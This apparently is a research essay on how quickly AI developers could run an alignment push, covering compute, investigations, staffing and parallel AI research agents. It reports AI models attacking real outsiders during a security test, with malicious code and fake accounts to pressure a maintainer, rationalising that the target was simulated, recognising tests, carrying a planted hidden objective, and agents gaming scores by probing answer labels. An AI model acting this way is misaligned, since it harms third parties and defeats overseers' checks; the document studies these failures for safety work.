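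Suppose the two-week training run in the 26-week example uses the critical batch size, and doubling both the chips and the batch size leaves the time per step unchanged. The doubled run needs 1.5 times Smin steps. The first bracket is then 0.5, so the second must be 2, and the run processes three times Emin examples. It finishes in three quarters of the time but uses 1.5 times as much compute.

| Chips | Steps | Examples | Length of the run | Total computing |
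|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present number | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin | 14 days | 1 |
| Twice as many | 1.5 × Smin | 3 × Emin | 10.5 days | 1.5 times |
| Four times | 1.25 × Smin | 5 × Emin | 8.75 days | 2.5 times |
| Ten times | 1.1 × Smin | 11 × Emin | 7.7 days | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | Smin | unlimited | 7 days | unlimited |

With ten times the chips, the developer can get one result after 7.7 days or ten different results after 14 days. Running ten experiments at once wastes no computing, so speeding up a single experiment makes sense only when everyone is waiting for its result.

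This run could never achieve the fourfold speedup mentioned in the earlier example, but a run that starts with much smaller batches could. At a fifth of the critical batch size, such a run needs six times Smin, and ten times the chips would reduce that to 1.5 times Smin.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) showed that the critical batch size is close to zero at the start of pretraining, rises quickly and then levels off. Enlarging the batches as training went on produced a slightly better model with a billion weights in 43 per cent fewer steps. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) found that the critical batch size grows mainly with the amount of training data, and much less with the size of the model. If the same holds for retraining, a run on a few thousand examples can use far fewer chips than pretraining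 can, but such runs are short anyway.

Developers can also shorten each step by splitting the model itself across more chips. This works until the chips spend too much of their time exchanging data.

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is also limited by how long each attempt takes, because the model has to finish a task before a program can grade it. If each attempt takes ten hours and the training needs a hundred updates in sequence, the run takes almost six weeks. Extra chips would allow more attempts per update, but each attempt would still take ten hours. A developer could let the model start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model would then learn partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself.

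### Failures that take days to appear

Chen and colleagues worry that automated alignment research will slow down as experiments take longer. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed about half an hour of training. Harder failures may appear only over days of work and may take many long runs to observe reliably.

Extra chips help researchers find rare failures sooner, but they don't shorten the wait for failures that develop slowly. If a failure occurs in one run out of a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. That is expensive, but with enough chips they can do all 3,000 at the same time. If the failure takes three days to develop, they have to wait three days whether they start one run or 3,000.

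Researchers who have a record of a failure can avoid most of the wait by restarting the model from just before it happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this after Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during an AISI test in July 2026. Agents on long tasks regularly replace their earlier work with a summary to avoid running out of memory. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited such a summary and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. They could then see how one extra piece of information changed its behaviour without repeating days of work.

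This makes it much faster to study a known failure. It is less useful for checking a fix, because a retrained model might act differently and, on the second day, do something harmful that isn't in any recording. A developer would still need new, full-length runs before trusting the model.

### Small models as stand-ins

Small models let researchers run many short rounds of experiments, which is useful if the results carry over to larger models. Chen and colleagues found that methods their agents had discovered on models with roughly two to seven billion weights still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But even those larger models were small by 2026 standards, and the methods addressed faults that small models already have.

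Wen and colleagues tried a bigger jump, from models of half a billion and four billion weights to Claude Sonnet 4. Their agents had used the small models to look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The researchers then tried one of the best ideas on Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The idea relied on the untrained model already having fairly clear preferences between answers, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they tried only one way of asking. If so, the idea might still work, but the team would have to run more rounds on the large model to find out.

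A stand-in is even less useful if it doesn't have the fault researchers want to fix. AISI put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and the less capable Opus 4.8 did so in 8 per cent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was zero for GPT-5.5, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Researchers who had used GPT-5.5 as a cheaper stand-in for Astra would have had nothing to fix. Järviniemi and colleagues add that when GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, they did so mainly because of practical obstacles, not because they had reasoned that it was wrong. Reading the weaker models' reasoning could therefore have given researchers some warning that the attack rates did not.

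A team could spend four days of each week on two-hour rounds with a small model and the other three on one long test of a large model. In 180 days it would complete about 1,200 small rounds, but only 25 tests of whether the results held on the large model.

### Getting to know a model

When a sprint begins with a new model, researchers can mostly reuse the tools they used to test its predecessor. AISI ran the same 100 exercises on models from two companies, using its own version of Petri, an existing program in which one AI sets up simulated situations for another.

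The same test can mean different things for different models. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of AISI's exercises that it might be in an alignment test. Newer Anthropic models considered this far more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and AISI left it out of the incident replays. A developer whose new model resembled Astra would have to spend the first weeks of its sprint making its tests more realistic.

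Researchers also have to learn each model's quirks, which can differ even between closely related models. Anthropic compared how three Claude models had come to attack real systems. Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation, and strong hints that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour. An internal research model of similar ability made the same mistake but stopped when it recognised that its target was real, though it carried on in most repeats of the experiment. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it didn't have permission. Researchers had to study each model to find out that clearer instructions about permission would have helped a lot with one of them.

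Knowing a model's predecessor does help researchers decide where to look for faults. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier models. Claude Fable 5, for instance, had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But none of Anthropic's pre-release tests combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution, so the company missed how serious the faults had become.

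A short review can miss worrying behaviour in a new model. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

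#### An audit with a planted fault

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that measured how quickly people can find something wrong with an unfamiliar model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents.

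Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. The successful teams used several methods, including searching the training data and looking for recognisable concepts in the model's internal calculations.

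Three days is encouragingly short, and a developer in a sprint would have all the access that the successful teams had. But the teams knew they were in an exercise, so they had good reason to expect there was something to find. The researchers had also put the objective into the model through documents that described it, which gave the teams clues. An accidental fault may come with no such documents, and a team that finds nothing after three days can't tell whether to stop.

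Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues) reports that a single agent solved it 13 per cent of the time, and that combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one success about 43 per cent of the time. More parallel attempts helped, but the gain was limited, probably because either the agents tended to miss the same things or the right answer was hard to pick out from many wrong ones.

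### How long the July 2026 investigations took

Real faults took months to investigate. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but the model instead tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, while Anthropic was also looking into its own similar incidents.

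| Date in 2026 | AISI's incident | Anthropic's own incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 25–28 July | Agents act against outsiders; AISI notices on the 28th | |
| 30 July | | Anthropic describes three incidents |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its first report | |
| August | | Anthropic finds a fourth |
| 9 September | | Anthropic publishes a full assessment |
| 28 September | AISI reports simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra | |
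| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate assessments | |

The dates come from the two organisations' announcements, except for the activity's start date, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes from AISI's technical report.

Finding out what had happened was fast. AISI published its account after a week. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of model activity before its first announcement, but in its hurry it missed a set that included the fourth incident. It later searched about 481 million records, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Much of this work can run in parallel, so adding chips and agents speeds it up almost proportionally.

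Anthropic took much longer to work out why its incidents had happened. On 30 July it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Researchers then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the rest of the record. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. By 9 September, 41 days after the first announcement, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue the task. A developer that acted only on the first diagnosis would have fixed the network settings without changing the model.

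AISI's investigation of its own incident reached a similar conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked every time even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. It also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, though many human programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the attack.

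Järviniemi and colleagues published this 87 days after AISI noticed the incident. Two investigations of that length, one after the other, would take almost all of a 180-day sprint. Neither organisation had established where the fault came from. Anthropic found no single cause in its training, and AISI lacked the information about training it would have needed.

These intervals are only upper limits on working time, because they include security work, writing, review, and agreeing on who could read unredacted records. A developer investigating its own model could skip some of that. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it still planned to analyse AISI's records, and 44 days later it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Having just done one such investigation doesn't seem to have made the next much faster, but Anthropic published on the same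 day as AISI and may have finished earlier.

A developer can also try to fix a fault before fully explaining it. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. In its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted in seriously harmful ways about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 might have recognised the simulation, so the real improvement could be smaller.

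### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have to learn the company as well as its models. The best record of how long this takes comes from METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which was not about alignment but required the same kind of access to internal data and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks over eleven weeks, and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, a week after the work ended.

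On the same day METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which concerned the models the company had on 15 July. The review took less than the sixteen weeks between 15 July and its publication, because Anthropic first had to write its own report. METR did the review as part of the larger assessment.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the aim is to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to the company's own.

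This should shorten the next assessment, because the evaluators will already know the tools and whom to ask. It won't reduce the time they need to interpret their findings as much. METR noted that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. If a developer brought in a similar team on the first day of a 26-week sprint and the work took as long as METR's, the team would publish its findings after twelve weeks, leaving fourteen to act on them. A team that had arrived a few months earlier could spend the first weeks of the sprint on the new model.

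## How many people can lead alignment research

METR's staff had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before, and their assessment still took eleven weeks. A developer that wants experienced outsiders for a sprint also has to find them in a small field. Nobody has counted the people who can lead alignment research, that is, who can choose a problem, direct other people's work on it and tell whether the results are real. But rough counts of everyone in AI safety give some idea of how many leaders there could be.

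### Counting the field

Stephen McAleese estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) raised the estimate to about 600, at 67 organisations. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy.

McAleese listed the organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made what the 2025 post calls "an intuitive guess" for each one. Technical safety is also broader than alignment. Of the 604 people in the 2025 list, 100 are at METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which mainly evaluate models, and 48 are at organisations that mostly train or house researchers. Only 12 are listed under theory or agent foundations (mathematical work on what it means for something to have goals).

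The figures for the leading developers are probably the least reliable. The list has 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40, and McAleese agreed that the method misses staff who work on safety only part of the time. It also misses academics who do safety research under another name. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects, over twice the 40 people in the 2025 list.

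Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and inferred that the current estimate was 50 to 100 per cent too low, which would put the 2025 total at 900 to 1,200 people. But part of the increase came from a change of method. The newer model applies each organisation's present staff count to every year since its founding, so it includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This also makes the field's growth look slower than it was. Continuing the fitted growth rate of 21 per cent a year gives about 730 people in 2026, and continuing the growth between the two headline estimates gives about 760.

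METR has grown more slowly than that, from 31 people in the 2025 list to 35 in August 2026. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to become many times larger but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). It was offering salaries of up to $503,000. METR later placed six people, about a sixth of its staff, inside Anthropic.

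### Does almost nobody work on alignment?

In June 2026 two AI safety workers, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett, argued in their post *PSA* that very few people work on alignment. Among those who do, they listed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They left out most work on evaluating models, monitoring them, and studying how misalignment arises, on the grounds that it contributes only indirectly to aligning a superintelligence. They first claimed in the post's title that almost nobody was working on alignment, but later called that title needlessly provocative and added the word "superintelligent".

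One commenter in the discussion of *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". The estimate includes people researching how to supervise AI at tasks people can't easily check, how training generalises, and what happens inside models. The commenter thought many lessons from aligning present systems would still matter for more powerful ones.

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, probably wrote the reply. He certainly took part in the discussion, because the writer of another comment in it quotes a 2016 passage as their own, and Christiano (2026) says in *Returning to ARC* that he wrote that passage. The views in the reply also match Christiano's. For example, the writer praises ARC's work and refuses to dismiss more incremental research.

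The two sides disagree about which of the field's work to call alignment, but hardly at all about what that work is. Nguyen and Barnett said they didn't feel strongly about where to draw the line. Readers still found it hard to see why they counted ARC's attempt to explain neural networks from first principles but not interpretability work that builds on existing methods, or why they counted Google DeepMind's research on debate but not other practical work. Someone else pointed out that a technique might need to work only for the earliest superintelligences, provided these had time to help align their successors. Far more current research is relevant to that goal than to finding methods that work at any level of ability.

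| Who counts | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in technical AI safety | 600 in 2025, perhaps up to 1,200 | McAleese's list and a reader's correction |
| People doing direct alignment work, including on present models | A few hundred in 2026 | The reply to Nguyen and Barnett |
| People in theory and agent foundations | 12 in 2025 | McAleese's list |

The relevant row for a sprint depends on whether existing methods are good enough. Christiano puts the chance that they break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent. If they do, the developer would need people who can invent new methods, and the last row suggests there are very few. Even if existing methods could work, Christiano thinks AI might take over because developers applied them badly. Hundreds of competent people could help apply them well.

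A critic of *Returning to ARC* objected that most so-called alignment research consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behaviour. If that's right, much of the relevant workforce works on developers' ordinary training teams and is left out of counts of safety researchers.

### What leaders do with their time

A good choice of problem can save more time than extra staff can. In the 26-week example, a leader who sees at the start that a line of research won't work saves a team one of its three rounds. If ten teams would have followed it, the leader saves eighty team-weeks. Newcomers mostly depend on someone else to choose their problem. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collects projects from four training programmes and treats each as a clue to the research agenda of the senior people behind it.

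Experienced researchers are also more likely to distrust a result that looks good. If a retrained model attacked outsiders less often in tests, an engineer used to raising benchmark scores might move on to the next fault. A researcher who has seen models recognise when they are being tested would first check whether that explained the improvement.

Christiano expects scarce human attention and coordination to limit every response to a crisis in alignment, with immediate threats using up much of that attention. AI help may not relieve the shortage if its strategic advice and conceptual research are still poor, or if people can't understand its ideas quickly enough to trust them. Leaders' time is also easily divided. Christiano, ARC's new executive director, spends one day a week working for the US government, and ARC was hiring a chief of staff to take over everything except research direction.

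### How many newcomers one person can guide

MATS, a fellowship of about three months that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, had about six mentors for 31 fellows in summer 2022, according to a comment on McAleese's earlier estimate. As a rough guide, if the whole field had the same ratio, the 604 people in the 2025 list would include about 100 leaders.

If each leader takes on five newcomers, Anthropic's transfer of 100 people would need 20 leaders. That looks manageable, since 20 is half of the 40 people McAleese counted at Anthropic. A sprint that moved 1,000 people would need 200 leaders, which may be more than the whole field has.

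The ratio could be higher or lower in a sprint. MATS mentors usually have other jobs, so a full-time leader might manage more than five people. Research managers can also take over planning and progress meetings, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. On the other hand, somebody has to check a newcomer's result closely before a developer retrains its best model based on it, whereas a fellow's project can fail without much harm.

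The developer could train more leaders, but that also takes time. Suppose it starts a six-month sprint with 20 leaders, and every leader can train one more in three months. It will have 40 leaders halfway through the sprint and 80 on the last day, too late for the last 40 to contribute. If the training began three months earlier, it would have 40 leaders at the start and 80 by the halfway point.

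Three months may be optimistic. Anthropic has a residency for established technical leaders that lasts six weeks to six months, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). The residents do research, so the length of their stay doesn't show how long they need to learn. But an experienced technical leader could easily spend half a sprint on a first alignment project.

Beginners are much easier to find. Research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three for every researcher in the 2025 list. MATS found in interviews that the shortage of experienced researchers led hiring managers to look for people who could contribute without much supervision. Few beginners can do that, so adding more of them would increase the demand for experienced researchers to supervise them.

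### Redirected insiders and outside specialists

A developer can recruit alignment researchers from elsewhere or its own capabilities researchers. The capabilities researchers already know the model and the tools, but most haven't followed the alignment literature.

There are far more potential recruits of this kind. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on AI capabilities, and argued that alignment was a machine learning problem that more of the capabilities workers could work on. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be developing faster than people can control it. The letter isn't evidence that the signatories would be good alignment researchers, but it suggests that many insiders would willingly move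 to alignment work.

Outside specialists, by contrast, often lack experience with the largest models. One participant in the *PSA* discussion said that the big companies now share much less, and that outsiders often can't use the largest models, let alone train them. A specialist may therefore know many ways retraining can go wrong without ever having retrained a model of that size. The developer also has to vet outsiders and give them access to its systems, while its own staff can start the same day.

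Gaps in knowledge of the tools are probably easier to fill during a sprint. A colleague or an AI agent can explain how to start a training run when somebody needs to know. Either could summarise the alignment literature too, but a summary won't give an engineer much practice at noticing when a promising result is false. This favours putting a specialist in charge of each group of insiders and having one insider look after the tools. It also favours hiring the specialists early, since a few dozen could make several hundred insiders more useful.

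### Why seniority might matter less

Most of the evidence for the shortage of alignment researchers comes from the people who hire them, and their own standards help to create the shortage. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, and some leave places empty. A developer in a sprint could lower its standards and find out whether people who would narrowly miss the usual standard do nearly as well as those who meet it.

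Parallel attempts can also make up for poor judgement. Suppose a senior leader's choice of approach is twice as likely to work as a junior's, and each team tries one approach per round for three rounds. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Chance that an approach works | One team | Ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, junior leader | 27 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 20 per cent, senior leader | 49 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
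| 1 per cent, junior leader | 3 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 2 per cent, senior leader | 6 per cent | 45 per cent |

With ten teams and fairly easy problems, seniority hardly matters. On harder problems it matters a lot, but twenty junior teams would do as well as ten senior ones, and AI agents could make it easy to add teams. Using more junior teams in place of senior ones works only if their attempts are independent and the test of their results is reliable. In experiments on problems that a program could score, AI agents did no better when people chose their research directions.

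Participants in the *PSA* discussion also debated trial and error. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained why it worked, and steam engines came about a century before thermodynamics. If alignment progresses this way, careful experimenters may matter more than people with a deep theory. One reply was that understanding helps people get something right the first time, since an inventor who knows nothing about germs might not think of boiling the can. That matters much more with time for three attempts than with 50 years. Another reply was that inventors could recover from their mistakes, whereas there might be no second try if an AI escapes control during an experiment.

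Before a sprint, developers could test how much seniority matters. They could ask senior and junior researchers to predict the results of a hundred planned experiments, then compare the predictions with what happened. If the two groups did equally well, paying for senior judgement about which experiments to run would make little sense. They could also repeat Anthropic's 2025 audit of a model with a hidden objective, adding an experienced alignment researcher to a random half of the teams. To test how well people spot false results, they could give both groups a mix of flawed and sound write-ups, then count how many flawed ones each group caught and how many sound ones it rejected.

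Anthropic's transfer offers a more realistic test. The company could record how long its 100 or more new alignment staff take to produce a result that can be independently replicated, and how many hours of a veteran's time each result needs. It could assign some groups a veteran leader and let others choose their own direction. Six weeks is too short to finish many projects, but it might be long enough to see which groups keep asking the veterans for help.

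## Experiments with parallel AI agents on alignment problems that can be scored

A hundred transferred engineers would need about twenty leaders to choose their problems and check their results. AI agents might need far less supervision on problems where a program can score the results. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026, and both times a few agents got further in days than experienced researchers had, although the researchers worked under tighter limits.

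### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment concerned weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for a future in which people have to train AIs more capable than themselves. In place of people, a small model labels a set of examples, often wrongly, and researchers train a larger model on those labels. The larger model might copy the small model's mistakes, but it also learned a lot in pretraining, and a good training method might bring out that knowledge instead.

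Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that scores 65 per cent has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean that the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

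Wen and colleagues had the models pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two researchers tuned existing methods by hand for seven days and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples its teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It searched the student's internal calculations for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones, then gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher.

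The comparison favored the agents, which could invent new methods and began with the people's code, while the two people tuned four published methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Their results on new tasks are a better guide to how well the methods work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code. The 0.47 was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

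The idea that gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, within the noise, may not have been the agents' best. The method Wen and colleagues describe transferring had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, while another method reached 0.97. They don't report trying the 0.97 method on Sonnet 4, so this experiment doesn't show whether it would have worked there. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless describes the transferred method as the winning one, and Anthropic's summary also calls it the most effective.

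### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example received. A second team of nine with no assigned directions improved more slowly and finished lower, at almost three times the human baseline, which puts it below 0.69.

The undirected agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They could read one another's findings on a shared forum but still duplicated effort. Like Trammell, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that copies have the same blind spots, which makes agreement among ten agents much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent researchers.

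The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of the ideas were alike, and many that sounded principled didn't work. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because it pushed agents into full training runs before they had tested the assumption behind an idea. Without one, they tended to run a quick test first. The agents also did better when they could browse a complete copy of everyone's findings than when they had a search tool, because they could come across results they wouldn't have known to look for. These lessons come from development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale.

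If these results hold up, a team of agents needs much less management than a human team. Someone has to write nine vague sentences at the start and then mostly avoid intervening.

### Gaming the score

Leaving the agents entirely alone would be a mistake, because they also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score went up.

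Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. When the limit was more practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

Catching such tricks takes time from people who are in short supply during a sprint. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

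### Ten faults and 1,601 methods

The second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, was closer to ordinary alignment work. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours on each of ten faults in small models and proposed 1,601 methods in total.

For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, which rewards methods that work broadly. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another scores 40 per cent across the two, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

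For the human comparison, 28 researchers submitted a total of 30 ideas on seven of the ten faults. They had an average of two and a half years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to write down each idea.

| Fault | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
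| Exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored | 96% | 5 | 0 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Answering harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
| Revealing private information | 57% | none | – |
| Seeking power | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Making claims a source doesn't support | 40% | none | – |
| Hiding uncertainty | 39% | none | – |
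| Agreeing with a user's mistakes | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

The agents outscored the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On the first fault, they did so immediately because every human idea had scored zero.

The agents won because they could test so many methods. They kept the best of about 150, while people had to submit their ideas without trying them out. At the pace of the deception run, five agents would test about twenty methods in 6.4 hours, so they needed perhaps twenty tested methods to beat the best of a handful of untested human ones. This suggests that an experienced researcher's single idea was still better than an agent's.

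The agents were also cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost up to $960, plus the cost of the chips. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, so a single idea could cost $1,200.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a larger difference for deception, where agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. The 20 per cent is probably the average of all the human ideas, since Chen and colleagues use that average for the comparison in their opening figure. The best human idea closed at least half of the gap.

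#### What the fixes cost

The agents' best methods also made the models a little worse at other things. A method failed the capability check only if a model's score on mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following fell by more than the measurement error. Because the tests were small, a score could fall 11 to 13 points before the method failed. Instruction-following got worse for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a newer web version of the paper, says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability and drops "reliably" from the title.

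A developer couldn't release a model that had become that much worse at following instructions. The developer would have to either spend part of the sprint repairing the damage or measure capability more precisely from the start and accept a smaller improvement in safety.

### Did human guidance help?

Chen and colleagues then ran 30 searches in which agents started from one of the human ideas and 30 in which agents chose their own starting points, on the same faults and models. Agents given a human idea had to try it faithfully before changing or abandoning it. Both groups ended with similar scores.

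Human research may still be necessary, since all the agents began by reading a survey of published methods, most of them presumably devised by people. For the fault of agreeing with users' mistakes, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. The experiment tested whether agents that already have the literature need one more human idea, and on these well-studied faults they didn't.

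Chen and colleagues also tested diversity directly, using the problem of models answering disguised harmful requests. Seven teams of five agents had no human idea, seven had one idea that all five agents shared, and seven had a different idea for each agent. The unguided teams scored slightly higher, but the differences were within the margin of error. Giving each agent a different idea broadened the search at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half, all three kinds of team were mostly using a single family of methods out of a possible eight.

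This appears to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found that different directions helped a lot. The later result rests on more evidence, since it had seven teams of each kind and Wen's study seems to have had one. But Wen's agents received vague directions and had to work out the details, while Chen's received finished proposals. In Wen's development runs, finished ideas did worse than vague ones.

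The problems also differed in how much was already known about solving them. Researchers had already worked out good ways to make models refuse harmful requests, so agents that converged on the usual approach may have been right to do so. The published methods for weak-to-strong supervision reached only 0.23, so converging early on one of them was more likely to be a mistake. This suggests that assigned directions are most useful on problems where nobody yet knows what works.

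Keeping agents' approaches different for longer might also help. In another test, Chen and colleagues rejected any proposal that an AI judge didn't rate as surprising. This raised the best score on agreeing with users' mistakes from 23 to 34 per cent, but made no difference on power seeking. In open-ended conversations, however, the surprising method was worse on agreeing with users' mistakes and much better on power seeking. With one run for each fault, this is only weak evidence that forcing agents to be different can help.

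#### Removing the forum and the literature review

Sharing results should reduce duplicated work. In one comparison, five agents closed 23.3 per cent of the gap on agreeing with users' mistakes in their first 150 methods when they had the forum and leaderboard, and 17.1 per cent when they didn't. If the difference is real, agents working in isolation still made almost three quarters as much progress.

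The literature review seemed to matter at least as much. Agents without internet access closed 29.4 per cent of the gap when they had a saved copy of the review and 20.7 per cent when they didn't. But the agents with the saved review also beat the team that had every resource, including the internet, which is hard to explain except by luck. Each figure comes from one run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating a run could change its result by more than the differences between these figures.

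### Agent-hours and elapsed hours

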